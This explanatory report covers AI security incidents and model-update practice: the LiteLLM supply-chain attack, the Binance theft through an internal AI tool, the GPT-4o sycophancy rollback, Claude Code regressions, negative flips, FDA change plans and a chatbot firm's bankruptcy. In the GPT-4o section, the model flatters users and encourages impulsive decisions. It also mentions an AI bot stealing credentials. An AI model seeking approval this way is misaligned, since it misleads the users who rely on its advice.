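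On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained code that searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent them to a web domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. The second version also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it could steal keys even if no program was using LiteLLM. The attackers did not change the public source code, so a developer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

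LiteLLM's maintainers say the false versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the block at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM told users to check anything installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions. The longest period is the safest assumption for a company deciding whether to replace its keys.

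The attack affected people who installed or upgraded LiteLLM in that period without specifying a version. Some had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package they used had installed it automatically. The hosted service was safe, and so was the official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), counts 434,000 affected software pipelines but does not establish how many of the 2,500 organisations lost keys.

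Users noticed the attack quickly because a bug in the malicious code made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed machines, as Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) explained. Without the bug, the code might have gone on collecting keys for days. FutureSearch, an AI research firm, was the first to report the attack to PyPI, as its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes.

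### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

The attackers appear to have got LiteLLM's publishing password through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Integrity360 reports that an autonomous AI bot stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project in late February. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the replacement was incomplete. In March, attackers used the remaining gap to tamper with Trivy.

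LiteLLM's build system automatically fetched a recent copy of the scanner Trivy for its security checks. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explained that the scanner shared an environment with the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. The scanner could read those passwords, though it didn't need them.

LiteLLM replaced its keys, paused new releases and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant. It compared 20 earlier versions with the source code and published their hashes so users could confirm they had a clean copy. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new build system that separates security scans from publishing.

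Removing the package did not make stolen keys safe, so LiteLLM told users to replace every credential on an affected machine. To find out which machines were affected, users needed the logs of their automated builds from 24 March, which LiteLLM published scripts to search. A company that had already deleted those logs would have had to replace its keys without knowing whether anybody had stolen them.

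### The Binance theft

Binance published its findings on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that manages its wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance detected this, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.

In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software missed. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that on 20 October the attackers used this computer to access an internal AI tool and took control of two more machines. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token for deploying software to Binance's systems.

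Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run their own program where it could reach the service that authorises transfers. Binance's first public statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen its wallets' private keys. The attackers did not need the keys, because they could get Binance's own service to sign the transfers.

*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first transfers took almost $400 million. Their size alerted Binance, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after it began investigating, and further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had no procedure ready for revoking the access involved and had to develop one during the attack. With help from other platforms, it froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI attributed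 the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool and the tool's access controls, and hired an outside firm to check its findings.

### How much AI mattered

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI in general, saying it is "just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts suspected the attackers of using AI to research their targets and deceive employees, but that nobody had confirmed this.

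Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said the other steps, such as the false recruiter and the reuse of stolen credentials, were familiar techniques. "None of it required a model," he said. He thought the new element was that the victim had an AI tool the attackers could use.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' use of AI to write code, because the engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. The connection is weak, since the malicious advertisement would have been just as dangerous to someone installing an ordinary text editor.

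Segal has the better case on the public evidence, although even he may overstate how much is known about the AI tool. Press accounts of Binance's report don't explain what the tool did on 20 October. It might have had standing access to employees' computers, in which case the attackers needed only one login. Or the attackers might have used it to send something harmful to colleagues who trusted it. Binance rebuilt the tool's access controls, which suggests that its permissions were at least part of the problem.

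### The parts around a model

Neither incident required the attackers to change a model, so the usual tests of a model's answers would have detected nothing. An operator has to maintain several other parts of the system:

- **Libraries** are packages of code written by other people. A typical AI application depends on a few that its developers chose and many more that those packages need.
- **Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens with which people and programs identify themselves. They build up in configuration files and on laptops, and often still work after everyone has forgotten them.
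- **Connected tools** let a model act, for instance by searching a database or running a command. Someone who takes over the model's account can use them too.
- **Permissions** determine what each person, program and tool may do. They tend to grow, because staff ask for more access when something doesn't work and seldom ask anyone to remove it.
- **Stored weights** need protection against copying and alteration. Cloud keys like those the LiteLLM code collected can open the storage in which a company keeps its weights. Some older file formats for weights can also contain programs that run on opening, so a downloaded model can be as risky as downloaded software.

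### Precautions that would have limited the damage

Version pinning means naming the exact version of a package to install, so that new releases aren't installed automatically. It works best with a hash of the file, because an attacker may be able to attach an old version number to new content. Pinning would have protected LiteLLM's users, and it did protect those who used the official Docker image. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a clean copy, the attackers would probably not have got the publishing password. At Binance, pinning would have made little difference, because the engineers were installing software that was new to them.

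A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component of a system and its version, including indirect dependencies. A company that had one on 24 March could have found every copy of LiteLLM within minutes, although an inventory can't stop an attack. Binance needed a similar list of credentials, showing which systems each one gave access to and how to revoke it.

Developers can sign their releases in the same way as training data. LiteLLM's attackers had the publishing password, so PyPI accepted their uploads as genuine. If LiteLLM had signed its releases and kept the signing key away from the build system, users who checked for a signature would have seen that the attackers' uploads lacked one. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which the attack did not affect. For PyPI, it is moving to credentials that expire quickly, so a stolen one is of little use.

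Key rotation means replacing credentials and cancelling the old ones, at intervals or after a suspected theft. It has to be complete, as Aqua's experience showed. Even complete rotation can't erase what an attacker has learned. Binance changed the first engineer's credentials in June, but by October his replacement computer held a new token worth stealing.

Least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access its task requires, would probably have helped most in both cases. A scanner needs to read code but not publish it, so LiteLLM could have run it on a machine with no publishing password. Segal described the deployment permission at Binance as "over-broad". If deploying software next to the wallet service had required a second employee's approval from a separate device, one stolen token would not have been enough. However, engineers would have to wait for a colleague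 when they needed to repair something at night.

With staged patching, an operator installs an update on a few machines first and on the rest later. This would have exposed fewer machines to the false LiteLLM versions, and the harm would have been smaller still if the first few machines held no valuable keys. It would not have prevented the Binance theft, which did not involve an update.

### Flaws found faster than maintainers fix them

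Operators cannot install a fix until someone has written it, and AI is now finding flaws much faster than maintainers repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It records these reports in a public ledger.

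The security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger. Its figures for September come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Most of those for November come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported on the same count:

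| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. About 4% of the flaws that maintainers knew about and that still counted as valid were marked fixed.

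VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is less fair because most of the findings are unconfirmed and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. If the same share of the rest is real, there are nearly 30,000 more unconfirmed flaws, though the reviewers may have started with the most convincing cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

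Anthropic's count of confirmed patches may also lag behind the repairs, because maintainers may have written some patches well before Anthropic recorded them. Even so, the count Anthropic gave at the end of November was only 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Checking the findings takes a lot of human work. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company's capacity for reviewing them as the bottleneck. The new service scans projects that ask for it. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. Checking false reports leaves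 maintainers less time to repair real flaws.

Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for the most serious flaws from January 2027. A disclosure period is normally the time a finder gives maintainers before publishing the details. A short period puts pressure on slow projects and lets users protect themselves sooner, but attackers may read about flaws that an overworked volunteer has not yet fixed.

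### When to install an update

Attackers can compare a published fix with the old code to find the flaw, which is the main argument for installing security updates at once. But on 24 March, the malicious code went to the people who always installed the latest version. Updates can also do damage without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

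How long an operator should wait before installing an update depends on what the update is for. In an invented example, one update in 200 is malicious or seriously faulty, and other users discover 80% of the bad ones within three days. An operator who waits three days therefore avoids a 0.4% risk of installing a bad update. If the update repairs a flaw that nobody is known to be attacking, the chance of a break-in might be 0.02% a day, or 0.06% over the three days, so waiting is safer. If criminals are already using the flaw and the daily chance is 5%, the risk over three days is about 14%, and the operator should install the update immediately. An update that only adds features can nearly always wait. The calculation assumes that a break-in and a bad update are equally harmful, so an operator would have to adjust it for its own system.

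Dholakia and Jaff plan to introduce a waiting period before LiteLLM upgrades to a new version of a package. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the false versions of LiteLLM itself. But this relies on somebody else discovering the problem first. If every user waited three days, the crashes that revealed the attack would have happened three days later. Waiting works only if security researchers examine new releases as they appear, or if some users install them early on machines that hold nothing valuable.

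The operator can sometimes reduce the danger before installing an update, for instance by turning off the affected feature or blocking access from the internet. That allows a day or two to test the update properly.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification on it that April and a European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The code and the standard both have 13 principles covering an AI system from design to end of life. They mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should".

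After deployment, developers must provide security updates where possible and notify system operators, who must pass the updates on to users. A developer that can't provide an update must have another plan for limiting the risk. Operators must log what the system and its users do so that they can investigate incidents. Analysing those logs for signs of a break-in is recommended but not required, and so is testing the security of a major update as if it were a new model.

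Other provisions address the weaknesses that the attackers exploited in 2026. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them, and follow secure practices for software from outside suppliers. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work, and the risk of granting them must be assessed. Organisations also need a tested incident response plan. Binance lacked at least the part that covers revoking access quickly.

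The two documents are very similar in substance and differ mainly in status. The code is government advice, while the ETSI standard contains precise provisions that a buyer can write into a contract and an auditor can check one by one. Neither is law, and neither sets a deadline for repairing a flaw or specifies how long to wait before trusting an update. An operator could meet the requirements by patching within a day or within a month, as long as it could defend its choice. Fixed deadlines would be easier to enforce, but they would push operators to install updates before anyone had reviewed them.

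The last principle requires a developer or operator that retires a model to involve the people responsible for the data and securely delete the data and configuration details. If it transfers a model or training data to another organisation, it must also dispose of its own assets securely, so that security problems don't pass from one system to the next. Configuration files often contain passwords and keys, which still work after the files are deleted. An attacker who copied them while the system was running can use them until the operator revokes them.

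## Updating a deployed model: the GPT-4o rollback and approval of changes in advance

Security patches change the software around a model, but developers also replace the model itself, often without changing its name. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. Four days later it began restoring the old one, because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

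About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. Besides paying compliments, the new version confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI published that account on 2 May, a few days after a shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The software developer Willison (2025) called the shorter account "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

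### The changes in training

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trained it on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Much of the model's behaviour depends on how heavily the developer weights each signal.

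The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small shift in weights can make a model more flattering. A user writes that he is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer explains the risks and scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback. Another praises his courage and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% and feedback for 30%, the careful answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI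 did not disclose its real weights, and it used more than two signals.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It ran safety tests, but those that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users. It also gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it.

The doubts came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

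OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions. It relied on the metrics, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal this fault. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people preferred and by how much they used the model. The new reward signal came from the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably earn it in a trial too, so the good result was weak evidence that the approval was deserved. The staff's impressions were more valuable than they looked because they did not depend on users' approval.

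### The rollback

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

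Few users could have known they were talking to a different model. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce the change in advance, and its release notes contained too little information. The rollback could not change the advice people had already received.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and promised to block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was staff impressions and the user trials looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, and to let volunteers try some versions early. These commitments are voluntary, and no outside body has to approve the next version of ChatGPT's personality.

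### Three faulty changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a comparable problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. Users complained for weeks that it had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cause was three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March | Users found the answers less intelligent | 7 April |
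| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | A bug repeated the removal at every turn, so the model forgot why it had done things | 10 April |
| An instruction to write much shorter messages | 16 April | The quality of the code fell | 20 April |

Anthropic knew from its tests that the first change would slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits, but it wrongly expected programmers to prefer the shorter waits. The other two faults got past its tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it from most of the staff who might have noticed. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

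The changes also overlapped. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. If it had made one change at a time and waited between them, it would probably have found the causes sooner, though improvements would have come more slowly.

None of the three changes touched the model's weights, and customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API noticed nothing. A company that recorded only which model it was running would therefore have found no difference in its records between a good day in February and a bad one in April. The record also has to include the system prompt, the default settings and the version of the program around the model.

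### How a better average hides new faults

Developers usually judge an update by its average score. But a new version can score higher than the old one and still fail at things the old one did correctly. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

(cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) ÷ (all test cases)

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses this definition. Some researchers instead divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives a higher figure, so it helps to check each study's definition before comparing results.

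Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. In 4% of cases a right answer becomes wrong, and in 6% a wrong answer becomes right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86% | 4% | 90% |
| Old version wrong | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The negative flip rate is 4% of all cases, or 4.4% of those the old version got right. If the system answers 10,000 requests a day, the update corrects 600 wrong answers and gets 400 wrong that were previously right. Half of the new version's errors are new to its users.

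The two averages do not show any of this. Accuracy could rise from 90% to 92% with no negative flips, if the update only repaired old errors, or with a flip rate of 8%, if every remaining error were new.

New errors can do more harm than old ones because people adapt to a system's weaknesses. If nurses know that a program often misreads handwritten doses, they check those doses. If an update fixes that problem but makes the program misread doses in scanned tables, the nurses won't yet know to check the tables.

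The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose one clinic sends 10% of the requests in the example and all the negative flips happen there. They would make up 40% of that clinic's requests, and its accuracy could fall from 90% to 50% while the overall average rose.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives a real example from Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3 was about four percentage points more accurate on average than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, in the paper's tests. But when both were asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

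### An experiment on reducing negative flips

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured negative flips in several families of small language models and tried to reduce them. For example, they compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 after fine-tuning both in the same way on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

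Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of the answers had flipped from right to wrong, so a slightly larger share must have flipped from wrong to right. In total, about one answer in five had flipped.

To reduce the flips, the researchers added a small set of weights, called a compatibility adapter, to the new model and trained the adapter on both versions' predictions. For each token in the training text, they trained it to imitate the new version if the model with the adapter predicted the token correctly, and the old version otherwise. The negative flip rate fell by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%, and accuracy rose to 79.53%.

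Part of that reduction comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors overall also tends to make fewer new ones. But the adapter cut total errors by only about a quarter, so it also made the remaining errors more like the old ones.

The method worked best when the two versions were about equally good. When Microsoft's Phi 2 replaced the much weaker Phi 1.5 on the same test, the flip rate was only 3.09% without the adapter, and the adapter raised it slightly. On school mathematics, an adapter that imitated the very weak Phi 1 lowered the accuracy of Phi 1's successor from 30% to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that a new model could inherit the old one's biases by imitating it. The figures may not apply to a large chatbot, because all of these models are small and several years old, and the researchers fine-tuned them for one task at a time.

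Another option is to keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign of those requests, such as low confidence in the new model or a large disagreement between the two versions. No sign worked best for every task and update. They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. In the three examples they discuss, using the better sign for each recovered between 29% and 40% of the negative flips (requests that the old model got right and the new one got wrong). Only one example showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, switching to the old model lost about as many correct answers as it recovered.

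A developer can also make a limit on the flip rate a condition for release. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how researchers have built such a limit into training, by improving the model as far as possible while keeping its flip rate at zero or below a fixed value. To measure flips, the developer must have kept the old version's answers to each test case, not only its average score.

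### Staged release and comparison on live traffic

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and raises the share in steps as long as nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault affects, though even 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was five million people.

An A/B test compares the old and new versions of a model on live traffic, with software assigning each user to one version at random. Random assignment matters because volunteers who ask for the newest version may use it differently from everyone else.

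The size of the trial also matters if the fault is rare. If it spoils one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 20,000 conversations has an 86% chance of including at least one spoiled conversation. But it would include only two on average, and nobody would recognise two complaints as a pattern. A trial of five million conversations would include about 500.

Sycophancy was a different problem because it was common and the trial still missed it. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, but more time might have helped. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery can be pleasant at first but become tiresome or harmful after several days. OpenAI released the update to all users over about two days and took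 two more to recognise the fault. If it had kept the update to a small share of users for a week, it would probably have heard the complaints before most users received it.

### Fixed version names

Businesses that build products on a model can protect themselves by requesting a fixed version, just as developers pin a software package. In OpenAI's API, "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one dated version, while "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently recommends. A business that uses a dated version can test its product against the next one and switch when ready.

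A fixed name identifies only the model, so the business's own system prompt and software can still introduce faults, as they did in Claude Code. The business also doesn't receive improvements until it switches to a new name. Keeping old versions running takes up expensive chips, so providers eventually withdraw them and force their customers to move.

### What a rollback requires

To return to an earlier version, a developer needs more than the old weights. It also has to keep:

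- the system prompt, default settings and filters that the earlier version used;
- the program that ran it, in a version that still works on the current machines;
- its test results, so that engineers can confirm that the restored system behaves as it did before;
- enough free computing capacity to load it without interrupting the service;
- a log of which version answered each request, so that the developer can find and warn the people affected.

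The new version may also have stored data that the old one cannot read. If an update changes the format in which a chatbot saves its memories of a user, the developer needs a way to convert them back.

The Claude Code faults are a rough guide to how long developers should keep previous versions. Anthropic took four days to withdraw the instruction on message length, but 34 days to restore the old reasoning setting. A developer that deleted the previous version after two weeks could have reversed only the first change.

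Some old versions are unsafe to restore. If the developer has since fixed a security flaw, returning to the earlier software would reintroduce it. If the developer retrained the model because someone had a right to have their data erased, restoring the earlier weights would bring the data back. The developer should therefore mark such versions as unusable when it makes the correction, because engineers responding to an emergency are unlikely to check whether a version is safe to restore.

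### Approval of changes in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic could release and reverse their updates without anyone's permission. In the United States, however, a manufacturer of medical software generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. An AI model can improve every time its developer retrains it on new data, and applying again each time would take time and money.

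With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA approves them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the agency issued a new version (2025) the following August. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the new version also covers which changes still require an application.

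The guidance consists of recommendations, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized.

### A plan for feeding tube software

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. A tube in the lung instead of the stomach is dangerous, so the program moves X-rays that seem to show a misplaced tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and work with more types of X-ray machine. The FDA doesn't specify numbers, so the percentages below are invented.

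The first part of the plan is the **description of modifications**. In it, the manufacturer writes that it will raise sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes that the program flags, from 85% to at least 90%, and lists the other machines it wants to support. It also has to state how often it expects to update the program, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general goal such as "improve the model" would not be enough.

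The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data collection and storage, retraining, testing, and delivery of the update to hospitals. The manufacturer must keep test images separate from training images, and the two sets should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer sets the pass mark before seeing the results. If a new version misses the mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release that change.

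The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the manufacturer compared it only with the previous version, and allowed each update to lose up to one percentage point of specificity, the share of correctly placed tubes that the program leaves unflagged. Five updates could then each pass while together lowering specificity from 92% to 87%. If the same limit also applied to the comparison with the original, the second one-point drop would fail.

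In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. A more sensitive program will find more misplaced tubes but may also raise more false alarms, each of which pushes another patient's X-ray further down the queue. The manufacturer could control this risk by adding a minimum specificity of 91% to the protocol. The assessment should also cover changes in combination, since making the model work with a new machine and making it more sensitive might each be safe alone but unsafe together.

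Suppose the manufacturer then retrains the program, and sensitivity reaches 91% with no loss of specificity. It can release the new version, update the instructions for use and tell the hospitals what has changed. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer also uses the same images to teach the program to recognise collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it was not in the plan, so the manufacturer has to apply again. It would also have to apply again if it made a planned change but decided which answers were correct by a method other than the one in the protocol.

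These tests measure averages, so an approved update could still contain negative flips. The FDA comes closest to addressing this in a list of questions for manufacturers, where it asks whether they will run the new model on data from earlier patients and report clinically meaningful differences. It also asks whether there is a plan for returning to a previous version. Manufacturers can do these things only if they have kept the earlier data and the previous version. The regulations cited in the 2024 guidance require them to keep their records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release.

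### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

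The supplier of the hiring system in Hamburg could plan to retrain its model every year on new applications, and set a limit on how far the average scores of men and women may differ. A new version within that limit would not need another assessment. The system would almost certainly need another assessment if the supplier added a function that rated applicants' video interviews.

The main difference from the American system is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews every plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a hiring system does its own conformity assessment, so it also approves its own list of future changes. An authority may see that list only if it later asks for the documentation. The rules for medical devices are stricter, and an independent testing organisation would usually have to assess the hospital's X-ray system.

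The EU rule can also affect customers, because under Article 25 a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. If the Hamburg employer retrained the model on its own staff records, it might become responsible for the technical documentation and the next assessment. The rule will have little practical effect until the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

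### Whether such plans could work for chatbots

Approval in advance suits the feeding tube program because its task is narrow. It receives one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, and doctors can agree on whether that answer was right. The manufacturer can list nearly everything an update might improve or make worse.

People use ChatGPT for homework, legal letters, computer code and marriage advice, so nobody could list in advance every way an update might change its answers. If OpenAI had written a plan in early 2025, it would probably have included limits for dangerous instructions and factual errors but not for flattery, because OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The April update could have met every limit in such a plan. Following the FDA's advice to test changes together would not have been enough either, because OpenAI did test the finished model with all its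 changes combined.

There is also a reasonable argument that a plan can be useful without covering everything. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all by much the same process, so it could have settled parts of that process in advance, such as a minimum trial period and whether staff doubts were enough to stop a release. The decision in April was difficult partly because OpenAI had to make it with an apparently successful model ready to launch. The company later promised to block releases on evidence such as staff doubts, which is a step towards this kind of plan, although no regulator enforces it. Once a developer has discovered a fault like sycophancy, it can also add a limit for it to every later plan.

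A plan that limits sycophancy needs a good measure of it, and sycophancy is hard to measure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can change its answer. It may give up a correct answer because the user objects without offering new information, or correct a wrong one because the user supplies evidence. If a plan limited only the unjustified changes, a developer could meet the limit with a model that never admitted a mistake. The plan would also need a test in which the user is right.

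The argument for plans is strongest when a business uses a general model for one task. If a hospital uses a chatbot only to draft discharge letters, it can save 500 old cases with the correct medicines and doses, run each new version on them, and count the negative flips before it switches. It doesn't need to know how the model performs on other tasks. But the hospital can do this only if the provider offers fixed version names and keeps the old version available until the tests are finished.

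## What happens to data and models when a service closes

When an AI service closes, its operator still has the users' conversations and the model's weights. If the operator is bankrupt, its creditors have an interest in selling both. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.ai, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. A sale now before the court would give a new owner the private chats of millions of people.

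### The sale of Character.ai

Character.ai lets people talk to invented characters. It has 12 million monthly active users, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a court filing reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). At least seven families have sued the company over suicides or mental harm that they attribute to its chatbots. By October, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

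The company filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Under section 363, the company can sell its assets free of most earlier debts and claims, so buyers pay more than they would if they took those on. The seller often signs a contract with an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price at auction.

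Character.ai had two bidders. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for most of the rest. In *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Hong (2026) found that the second bidder was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.ai selected it.

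Both bidders won at the auction on 1 December. Character.ai then valued the bid from Smirks and Pangs at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs would get the app, the brand, the AI models, and the users' accounts and chats. Well over a third of the money comes from Disney's licence, which excludes the app and the chat histories.

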